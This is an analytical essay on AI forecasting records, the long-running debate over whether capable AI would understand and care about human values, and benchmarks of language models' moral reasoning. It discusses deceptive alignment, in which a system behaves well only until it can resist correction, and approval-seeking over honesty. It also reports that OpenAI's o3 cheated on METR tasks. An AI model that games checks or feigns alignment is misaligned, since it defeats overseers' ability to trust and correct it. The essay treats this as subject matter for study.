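Surveys give a less selective record, because researchers choose the tasks in advance and forecasts that prove wrong stay in the record. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports when 352 machine-learning researchers, surveyed in 2016, expected AI to reach 32 milestones. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The respondents gave dates but not reasons, so a late date shows only that they thought a task was hard.

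Half the respondents had to name the year by which a task would have a given chance of being feasible. The others had to give the chance for a given year, which tends to produce later forecasts. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives dates that match the median answers of the first group alone:

| Task | 2016 forecast, both groups | 2016 forecast, Alexander's figures | 2022 forecast, Alexander's figures | When AI did it |
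|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| A good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translation as good as a fluent amateur's | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | By 2025 |
| Top-level Go with no more practice than a person gets | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by early 2023 |
| Folding laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |

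The dates in the last column depend partly on judgement. Alexander counted the essay milestone as met in 2023, but Levermore (2023), who scored the same list that February, did not. The translation date is based on the 2025 WMT contest.

The 2016 panel's accuracy on the essay date depends on which answers you use. Alexander was amazed that the panel had got it exactly right, but the combined forecast was three years too late. The surveys have no forecast for ordinary Go, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the first survey.

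Levermore tested the 2016 forecasts more systematically with a Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. This was a single shuffle, but it suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. Their mistakes had a direction, though. Writing and programming arrived sooner than they expected, while game playing and robotics took longer.

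The 2022 panel seems to have done much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than its median forecasts and none came later. This comparison is a bit unfair, because all of those forecasts were for 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. The panel's forecast of 2025 for simple Python programs is harder to excuse, because AI had already written them in 2021. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

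Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever year it is. If so, the predicted dates should move later as time passes, and they did, by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

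If Alexander is right, the forecasts largely reflect how hard a task feels. People who say "You couldn't do that without real understanding" may often be expressing the same feeling. If so, their claim deserves about as much weight as the forecast dates.

One of the biggest forecasting misses was in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version of the same paper). AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, after three years. The survey question ruled out further human help, and a mathematician worked with Claude on that proof, but OpenAI's model had solved many other open problems a month earlier.

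Forecasters have kept making this sort of mistake even over short periods. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath in 2024, already beating the median forecast for the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

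### Who moved the goalposts?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Alexander describes the history of AI as people promising to call a machine intelligent once it does some task, then changing their minds when it does. The early tasks were conversation, chess and the trophy-and-suitcase puzzles. People then suggested art, poetry, original proofs, hard scientific problems and getting someone to fall in love with the machine. He says AI reached these later milestones "in the most ambiguous way possible". For instance, it could invent new proofs, but only in one field and not ones that anybody wanted.

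That example has dated badly, since mathematicians very much wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The usual reply is that the old tests were poor measures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that playing chess well is a sign of general ability in people because they need that ability to learn the game, but that a machine's makers can produce the same skill by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice. He therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much practice it gets.

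The survey question about Go tests almost exactly this. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. On those figures, AlphaGo needed 2,000 times as much practice, so its victory was more impressive for how well it played than for how efficiently it learned.

Mitchell adds that researchers encourage the confusion by naming tests after human abilities. If a program gets a high score on a test of "reading comprehension", people assume it can do whatever a person with that score could do.

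Chollet's reply works well for Deep Blue, because critics can say exactly what it lacked and anyone can check. It works less well when critics name the missing ability only after a machine has passed the test. Chollet avoided this by publishing a set of visual puzzles in 2019, each of which requires working out a new rule from a few examples. In December 2024 o3 solved about 76% of them within the contest's spending limit. Chollet called this a breakthrough but not general intelligence, and a harder set followed in 2025. He had said in advance what he was trying to measure, which weakens the charge that he changed the standard afterwards.

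### Alexander's three readings

In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI had kept surprising people for decades by doing more and more without general intelligence. In the 2024 post, he suggests three lessons we might draw from the milestones AI has reached, and he endorses all three.

One possible explanation for the pattern is that it's unexpectedly easy to mimic intelligence without having it. ELIZA fits this explanation well, and so does Deep Blue if intelligence has to be general. The explanation works less well for networks like Othello-GPT, where researchers have looked inside and found that the network uses a model of its domain.

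Another is that our egos are too fragile to ever credit a machine with intelligence. This is probably partly true, but "ever" is too strong. Hofstadter, for example, changed his mind about language models even though he disliked the conclusion.

Alexander's last suggestion, which he finds the most convincing, is that intelligence always consists of parts that don't look intelligent. Once we see how something works, it looks like search, statistics or pattern matching, and only minds whose workings we can't see still seem magical. McDermott said much the same about Deep Blue in 1997. This is a good reason not to dismiss a system merely because we know how it works. Alexander also suggests that "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, but that doesn't follow. A chess chip and a language model both work by mechanical steps, but only the language model can also explain what checkmate is.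 Even if we stopped using the word "intelligence", we could still ask whether a translator has to know how big a toy box is.

### Betting on a new task

Suppose someone says that no machine could manage a building site without understanding how builders work. You might try to turn the record into odds with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

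(times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of trials + 2)

Narrow systems did two of the seven tasks in the first table, so the chance that one will do the next task is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. If we count the five language-model cases as a single trial, narrow systems account for two of three trials, and the chance is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The estimate depends mostly on how we count the cases because so few of them are independent.

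Looking at the new task itself is more useful. A building site has no exact rules, and nobody can run millions of practice sites or score the results automatically, so a narrow method like those that won at chess and Go seems unlikely to work. A system that managed sites well would probably know a good deal about builders. I am fairly confident of that, but much less confident about when such a system might arrive, because site work is partly physical and the experts were too optimistic about robots.

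We also couldn't infer from good average results how the system would handle a rare emergency. KataGo had beaten nearly everyone for years before anyone discovered its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

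## Would a competent machine understand what people want? The dispute from 2007 to the present

A machine that knew enough about builders to manage a construction site would presumably know what they want and what would horrify them. Since at least 2007, people who worry about advanced AI have argued with their critics over whether such knowledge would make a powerful machine safe.

Critics such as Richard Loosemore and Steven Pinker think a machine clever enough to be dangerous will understand what we mean by a request, so it won't carry the request out in some monstrous way. Nick Bostrom and Rob Bensinger agree that the machine will understand us, but see no reason why it should therefore do what we meant. Chess suggests another possibility, that a machine might become very capable without understanding people at all.

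Both sides talk about what a machine "wants" or "cares about". They mean only that it chooses actions because of their consequences, which does not require assuming that it feels anything.

### The mother in the burning building

The best-known story in the debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. But you have an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time unless the outcome you chose occurs. If you choose heads and toss a coin, you will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails.

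The Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English, but it can scan its surroundings and match patterns. So you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The arithmetic explains why. The chance that you end up seeing an outcome is proportional to

ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

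In Yudkowsky's example with a coin, a reset follows 99% of heads and 1% of tails, which turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Here is the same sum for the fire, with invented figures:

| What happens | Distance from the centre | Ordinary probability | Chance of no reset | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her out | 30 metres | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹¹ |
| The gas main explodes | 100 metres | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |

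The rescue was initially 10,000 times as likely as the explosion, but the Pump makes the explosion 100 times as likely as the rescue.

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagines asking a wish-granting machine, the Outcome Pump, to get your mother out of a burning building. It might do this by blowing up the building. If you ruled that out, she might still fall out of a window and break her neck, and you would also have to tell the Pump about burns, trauma and the family dog. Yudkowsky asks whether you would trade a convicted murderer's life for hers, or two murderers' lives, or every surviving copy of a piece by Bach. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because you can't predict which of these judgements a particular rescue will depend on.

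Since your brain is finite, a computer program of finite length could reproduce every judgement you would make. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest such program the Kolmogorov complexity of those judgements. Yudkowsky claims that this length is large, so any short wish leaves out most of the information in those judgements.

In May 2024 he added a note to the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines (ones far more capable than any human) to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He says he never thought this, and that the story is about how much information human values contain, not about an AI. He thinks the amount matters because we would have to get all of that information into a superintelligence's goals.

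The text supports him. The Pump can't read English, so its failure isn't evidence that a clever machine would misunderstand us. But the story doesn't cover the case that interested most of its readers, a device that knows what you mean when you tell it what you want.

### "Only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English"

In 2010 some commenters on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued about how seriously to take his worries. One of them could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but not a superintelligence controlling Earth's destiny.

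Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. The commenter compared the sceptic to someone sixty years earlier who could believe that a computer might play legal chess, but not that it might beat several grandmasters at once. Yudkowsky wrote "Well said" and that he would have to try to remember the line.

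A third commenter objected that a few decades earlier the same person would have said just as eagerly that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than playing good chess, which had almost certainly proved false. Others answered that understanding English takes a much deeper model of the world than playing chess does. One of them thought a fairer comparison would be a program that could learn to play chess or any other board game expertly without having the rules built in. MuZero later did roughly that for chess, Go and shogi without posing a threat to anyone.

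The line Yudkowsky liked is a prediction about timing and doesn't mention values. It treats English as nearly AI-complete, so a machine that had mastered it would have little further to go. By 2025, machines were translating as well as professionals in many languages, but they still don't control the Earth. You could fairly defend the line by saying that "modestly harder" might mean ten or twenty years, though someone could have made the same defence for chess.

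### Too clever to misunderstand

The AI researcher Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that stories in which well-meant goals lead to disaster contradict themselves. One of his targets was a MIRI publication suggesting that a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might rewire people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars. He wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

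Another target was an example of Yudkowsky's, in which programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces, then build a superintelligence whose goal is to produce whatever the network recognises. The superintelligence might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had replied in 2006 that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one.

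Loosemore thought that these stories depended on an outdated design, which he called canonical logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements and has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. It chooses the action with the highest expected score. He accused his opponents of assuming that a machine like this never doubts its conclusions. He argued that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its calculations short. If its programmers told it that the plan with the jars came from a design error, Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself rather than reply "I don't care".

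His alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system has no single formula that could be wrong, and its plans have to fit with all its knowledge. He pointed out that nobody had ever built a logical AI with human-level intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive were all swarm systems.

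He was largely right about the design. Nobody wrote down a large language model's knowledge as a list of statements, and the model interprets a request using a huge amount of context. But his seven billion examples are less reassuring than he suggests. Intelligent people have supported forced sterilisation, for instance, knowing that the victims objected.

Loosemore also proposed checking code, a part of the program that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them before asking. A strict rule to ask first would prevent this, but an instruction to obtain as much approval as possible would not,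 and a programmer might easily write the second while intending the first.

Steven Pinker made the same argument more briefly in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He called the disaster stories "self-refuting" because they assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argued that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that only in a television comedy would a robot told to "Grab the waiter" pick up the maître d' and hold him over its head. Pinker also thought that people would test such a machine before giving it control of anything important.

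A few paragraphs earlier, Pinker had answered the fear that robots will want to conquer us by writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people crave power because natural selection made them that way. This fits badly with his argument about misunderstanding, because if wanting is separate from intelligence, a brilliant machine needn't want to do what we meant any more than it needs to want power.

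### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, had made this point in 2013 against an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. His slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care.

Bensinger distinguishes a system's beliefs from its goals. A superintelligence's beliefs would include an excellent description of what people value. However accurate that description became, it would not by itself give the system the goal of doing what people want. Similarly, a satnav may have your home on its map and still direct you to whatever address someone typed in.

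For a machine with a utility function, you can see the distinction in the formula it uses to choose. The expected score of an action is the sum, over everything that might result, of

probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome

The machine's beliefs supply the probabilities and its goal supplies the scores. Suppose it scores outcomes by the number of smiles. Telling jokes will certainly produce 1,000. Fitting electrodes to people's faces has a 90% chance of producing a million, so its expected score is 900,000. Then the machine learns that people would hate the electrodes and fight back, which cuts the chance of success to 20%. The expected score drops to 200,000, and electrodes still win easily. (These figures are invented.)

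Everything the machine has learned about our values goes into its probability estimates. If the chance of succeeding with electrodes fell below 0.1%, the machine would tell jokes instead, and it would appear to have come to share our view of electrodes. It would go back to using them as soon as it became strong enough that no one could stop it.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't just tell a machine to do what we mean, because they would have to write that instruction into its first version, before it is clever enough to understand it. He assumes that a modest "seed" AI would improve itself into a superintelligence, guided at every step by the goal its programmers gave it at the start. If they had got that goal wrong, the superintelligence could easily work out the mistake but would have no reason to correct it. If programmers did find code that made a machine reliably care about their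 real intentions, they would have solved the problem rather than avoided it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) takes the same view. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which it achieves by interfering with their facial muscles. The summary accepts that such a clever AI would know what we meant ("Yes, it knows"), but its goal is still to make people smile.

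This rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis seems hard to deny, but it only concerns what is possible, not how likely a particular way of building machines is to produce one that knows what people want and doesn't care.

The thesis does provide an answer to Loosemore. A comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of his paper, points out that a machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still not regard its goal as a mistake, because it uses that goal to decide what counts as a mistake. When the programmers protest about the jars, it can agree with everything they say about their intentions and still continue.

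Loosemore's defenders replied that no sensible engineer would isolate a machine's goals from the rest of its knowledge. They compared doing so to designing a car whose wheels fall off when you press a button on the dashboard. The question was now about engineering rather than logic, and in 2014 nobody had a general-purpose machine with which to settle it.

### Power without any understanding

In most of these arguments, both sides assume that a very capable machine would understand people. Deep Blue is a reason to doubt that, and the Outcome Pump is an extreme example, a machine that has enormous power but understands nothing.

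Bensinger's seed AI is a milder case. It only has to be good at programming to improve itself, and he notes that a good programmer needn't be a good moral psychologist. Such a machine could therefore become dangerous while it still understood people poorly. Pinker's question about how it could be so brilliant and so imbecilic would then have the same answer as it does for chess programs.

It seems quite possible for a machine with a narrow job to be competent without understanding what people want. A program that only looks for profitable trades could ruin thousands of people without containing any information about them except prices. This is much less likely for a machine that runs a company or negotiates treaties. Anything that deals with people well over long periods will need to predict what they want, if only to get its way. But it would be rash to take that kind of understanding as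 a sign of goodwill, since a successful con artist also understands the victims' wishes very well.

### What GPT-4 changed

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it would not suggest blowing up the gas main if asked how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building. Many people concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had overestimated how hard it would be to make machines understand what people want. Yudkowsky and his colleagues usually replied that they had always expected machines to understand this and had worried about making them care.

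In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett accepts that answer but says it leaves something out. He separates three problems:

| Problem | What you have if you solve it | Barnett on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A system that knows what people value | It does, and MIRI always expected advanced AI to |
| Specifying | A function you can consult about how good any outcome is | Getting close to an average person's judgement, in text |
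| Caring | A system that acts to bring about what the function rates highly | He doesn't claim this |

Specifying values differs from understanding them, because a system could understand your values perfectly but lie about them or not answer when you ask. People can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good and which are bad, and check its written answers. Barnett expected people would soon be able to consult its successors as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as reliable as an ordinary person.

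He then shows that MIRI's researchers had described specifying what people want as a hard problem in its own right. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out most of what Mickey cared about.

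Barnett even reads Bensinger's slogan this way. To him, the genie in that essay cares about the function its programmers gave it and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant to write. The disaster therefore begins with a badly specified goal, and Barnett thinks MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic than before if GPT-4 makes it easier to specify goals well.

Barnett argues that the essay on wishes does not require a guide to values to be far better than an average person, because it refers to the judgements you would make and treats them as already contained in your brain. This is a reply to the possible objection that no one could trust a superintelligence with a guide that fell short of that standard.

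That is a fair reading of the essay, but there is a more practical difficulty. GPT-4 gives good answers about the outcomes people normally ask about (researchers have since tested its moral judgements much more thoroughly). A powerful machine trying to maximise GPT-4's approval would look for whatever outcome gets the highest rating, however strange. It might well find one that GPT-4 misjudges, much as the program trained to beat KataGo found that KataGo misjudges rings of stones. Barnett's definition requires a function that a machine can optimise safely, which is a much stronger requirement than answering ordinary questions sensibly.

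### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as which outputs a person will approve of. He sees a deep theoretical divide between getting something into a machine's predictions, which is straightforward, and getting it into its preferences, which isn't. He argues that the complexity of our wishes makes the second job harder, because we would have to install something large and intricate instead of a single bit. In his view, better predictions help only as smoother ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

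Barnett protested that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand humans. He suspected that Yudkowsky was answering the many other people who had made that accusation.

A commenter restated the disagreement in a way Barnett found reasonably accurate. In this restatement, Yudkowsky says that human values are a small target, so a machine won't come to care about them by chance, while Barnett says that we can now describe the target in a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Someone else replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short message, and that nobody thinks telephones solved the problem.

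The retort is right that people have always been able to ask each other what is good, and that having someone to ask doesn't make a machine follow the advice. But a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, while a language model can judge millions of cases during another system's training. Developers already use models this way, so GPT-4 is at least a more useful adviser than the stranger.

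Soares had set out a position similar to Yudkowsky's before Barnett's post, which quotes it. He has long held that most of the problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that only a small part is choosing what to point it at. He remembered people saying that of course an AI could learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. He accepted that language models had removed one possible difficulty. An AI might have developed with hardly any exposure to humanity and found us completely alien, but language models are trained on human writing.

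Soares also distinguishes the complexity of value from its fragility. Even if a machine easily learns what we value, it also learns many similar things, such as what people think they want or what their behaviour suggests they want. If a superintelligence pursues one of these instead, he expects the result to be almost worthless by our standards, because a goal that resembles our values can lead to very different outcomes when something very powerful pursues it to an extreme.

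Another comment under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* turns this into a more exact argument. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal consistent with the rewards, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. If it takes 110 bits to describe what we intended and 100 to describe some rival that earns the same rewards, the rival is 2¹⁰ times as likely, or about a thousand times. A system with a better world model has more ready-made concepts for a goal to refer to, which might cut the two descriptions to 30 bits and 20. Our values have become much easier to describe, and the odds against them are the same as before. (The comment gives no numbers, and nobody knows the real ones.)

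This is probably the best answer to Barnett, because it explains how his observation could be true and still not matter much. But it doesn't establish that the gap stays the same. Learning from human writing might shorten the description of honesty more than the description of some alien goal.

Barnett and Yudkowsky both seem to have a point about the history. MIRI's researchers wrote at length about how hard it would be to specify a goal, but Yudkowsky had also long thought that the worst difficulty lay elsewhere. How much GPT-4 should reassure them depends on how much of the overall problem lay in specifying a goal. In what Barnett admitted was a caricature of their view, that share was 1%.

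### Human concepts, learned early

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's methods will give machines a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe once the machines are far more powerful. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured those of our ancestors who had more descendants. People who learn this don't start to disapprove of contraception.

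The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, examined this argument in an essay about the book. He points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. Language models, by contrast, have to learn what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" early, before developers train them to behave in those ways. Carlsmith cites Bensinger's slogan to acknowledge that knowing what a word means isn't the same as acting on it, but he thinks that having the concepts so early makes a system's motives more likely to involve them.

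He also thinks the evidence from existing models somewhat favours this view, because fairly simple training has produced decent behaviour that mostly carries over to new situations. He complains that worried researchers count each bizarre incident as a sign that the problem is hard, but refuse to count the many more uneventful conversations as a sign that it's easy.

The uneventful conversations deserve some weight, but less than their number suggests. The machine that tells jokes only because it can't get away with using electrodes would also produce many of them.

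Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that language models' motives, to the extent that they have any, are very strange, and some of the models' private reasoning that researchers have recorded gives him a creepy impression of an alien mind. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he wants something less ambitious from AI. A machine might need exactly the right values if it is going to rule the universe, but one that follows instructions and refuses to lie or seize control can be odd in many ways, as long as it refuses on the occasions that arise. He compares it to a photo classifier, which may be reliable enough to use even though someone can fool it with images that wouldn't fool a person.

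But a photo classifier doesn't make plans, and a machine that does may find a harmful option its scruples don't quite cover. Carlsmith admits his approach doesn't remove this danger, and says that relying on alien minds to turn down power would be extremely dangerous. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether it might work, but shares their alarm that anyone would have to try it.

### Does it matter that language came first?

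Bostrom and Bensinger assumed that programmers would write down a goal first, and that the machine would come to understand people only later, as it became more intelligent. Bostrom noted that programming languages have no word for happiness, so programmers would ultimately have to define it using mathematical operations and memory addresses. By the time the machine learned what happiness was, it would already have some other goal, and might be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing it.

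Language models reversed much of this order. They get a good idea of what happiness is from text, and developers shape their behaviour afterwards, while people can still switch them off and try again. Barnett guesses that MIRI found specification so daunting partly because its researchers expected machines to understand language only just before they became superintelligent, too late for that understanding to be used. The remark that Yudkowsky praised in 2010 fits this guess. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

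The new order does weaken one of Bensinger's arguments. You still can't ask a superintelligence how to build it safely, but you can ask a less powerful system that understands English and use its judgements in training the next one, without having to define happiness in terms of memory addresses.

Early understanding helps less with the problem of getting a machine to care about what people want. Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers, and people decide which answers are honest. A model that already has the concept of honesty could come to value it. But the model also has the concept of what its judges will approve of, and could come to value that instead. Both goals lead to the same answers when the judges are right, but when the judges are mistaken, seeking approval earns more reward. Early understanding therefore makes the right goal available, along with rival goals that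 fit the training slightly better.

Understanding what people want also makes a system's good behaviour harder to interpret. If a system kept fulfilling people's wishes without knowing anything about them, we would suspect that its goals matched ours. A system that knows exactly what its trainers hope to see could behave the same way for almost any reason, including a plan to do something else later. The comment about simplicity calls this last case deceptive alignment, and treats it as the main alternative to a system that has the goals we intended.

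The advantage of learning language first may also shrink, because developers now train models much more heavily against automatic checkers. A model will still have what it learned about people from text, but that knowledge may influence its behavior less. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's research tasks even though it could state that users wouldn't want it to.

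## Tests of moral understanding, 2020 to 2026

Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made human values easier to specify because its judgement was approaching an ordinary person's. Researchers had already been testing the moral judgement of language models. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with answers that most people would accept. A model does well by predicting those answers. A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a model based on a large collection of people's judgements. It gave a brief verdict on any situation a user typed in, for example that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is bad.

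Delphi was a surprise. The philosophers Zhu and Lazar recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that many people had expected such a machine to need either a moral theory written in code or a way to learn values from people's choices. Training on internet text and then on human feedback was enough for at least some moral reasoning.

ETHICS and Delphi both focus on moral verdicts, as did most of the work that followed. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. Real requests rarely do this. Someone who wants help with a redundancy letter might mention in passing that the employee has just announced a pregnancy, and the model has to notice that this matters.

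### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in Nature for better tests. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally acceptable answers or actions) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable).

Suppose two models both give the answer that you should return a lost wallet. One model's answer depends on the owner wanting it back, and the other's on "lost wallet" and "return it" often occurring together in text. You can only tell the models apart by testing an unusual case, such as a wallet that its owner threw away on purpose.

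The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of Haas's, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that in recent studies many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. "You can perform well but not understand," May said. Haas, May and their co-authors think competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, evidence you would want before letting it allocate organs for transplant.

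Researchers have described three obstacles to testing models for moral understanding. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may only be reproducing moral reasoning from its training text. Because that text includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, the researchers recommend inventing new dilemmas, including a case of artificial insemination with very complicated family relationships.

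Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations interact and some facts are morally irrelevant. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should depend on the party but not on the day.

The last problem is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and the law, so a test with a single set of right answers may be unfair. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models' answers, as a tendency to answer from several incompatible standpoints instead of a stable one.

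That paper also mentions a stronger sense of "moral competence", which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says current models don't have it. May doubts that they are competent even in the weaker sense, but thinks future systems might be.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues, grades moral reasoning rather than only verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. These criteria total 23,018.

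The score is roughly

weight of the criteria satisfied ÷ total weight

Suppose a list has one argument worth 3 points, another worth 2, and a mistake that earns 3 points if avoided. An answer that makes the first argument, omits the second and avoids the mistake scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. Another language model marks the answers.

On average, the private reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. The first figure slightly overstates the models' moral reasoning, because a model can avoid giving harmful advice by saying little. In one dilemma, GPT-5 mini identified the risk that pupils who rely on an AI chess tutor might stop thinking for themselves and play worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

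Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, programming or general reasoning. In all five model families compared, a smaller model beat the largest. This may be because smaller models write out more of their thinking and so mention more of the points on the scoring list. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

Zhu and Lazar reply that the models are better at moral reasoning than these scores suggest. (Lazar had also co-written the sceptical survey of 69 papers.) A single answer to a dilemma is unlikely to include every relevant point, and writing one is a different task from writing the list used to mark it. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the experts' own task, writing a list of criteria for each of 100 dilemmas. The same marking model then checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's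 list, counting important points more heavily:

| Model | Experts' points in the model's list | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three leading models included far more of the experts' points in their lists than in their answers, so leaving a point out of an answer doesn't prove that a model is unaware of it. But the four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) did nearly as well on the lists, and two beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

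It is unclear what this measure distinguishes. Listing the considerations in a dilemma may be easy, even for small models, and the marking may also be generous. Each list has 20 or more items, and the marker only had to say whether any of them made the same underlying point as the expert. Some items would suit any dilemma, such as logically connecting the facts and moral considerations to the proposed action, which DeepSeek listed for a case about cooling the climate with aerosols.

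A simple control would be to give the marker a list written for a different dilemma. If the marker found 60% of the experts' points in that list too, 85% would be much less impressive. Zhu and Lazar don't report trying this. In a separate comparison over 500 dilemmas, they used a numerical measure of how similar two criteria are and found no close match for 46.5% of the experts' points. This measure can miss a match when the same point is worded differently, so it probably finds too few matches rather than too many.

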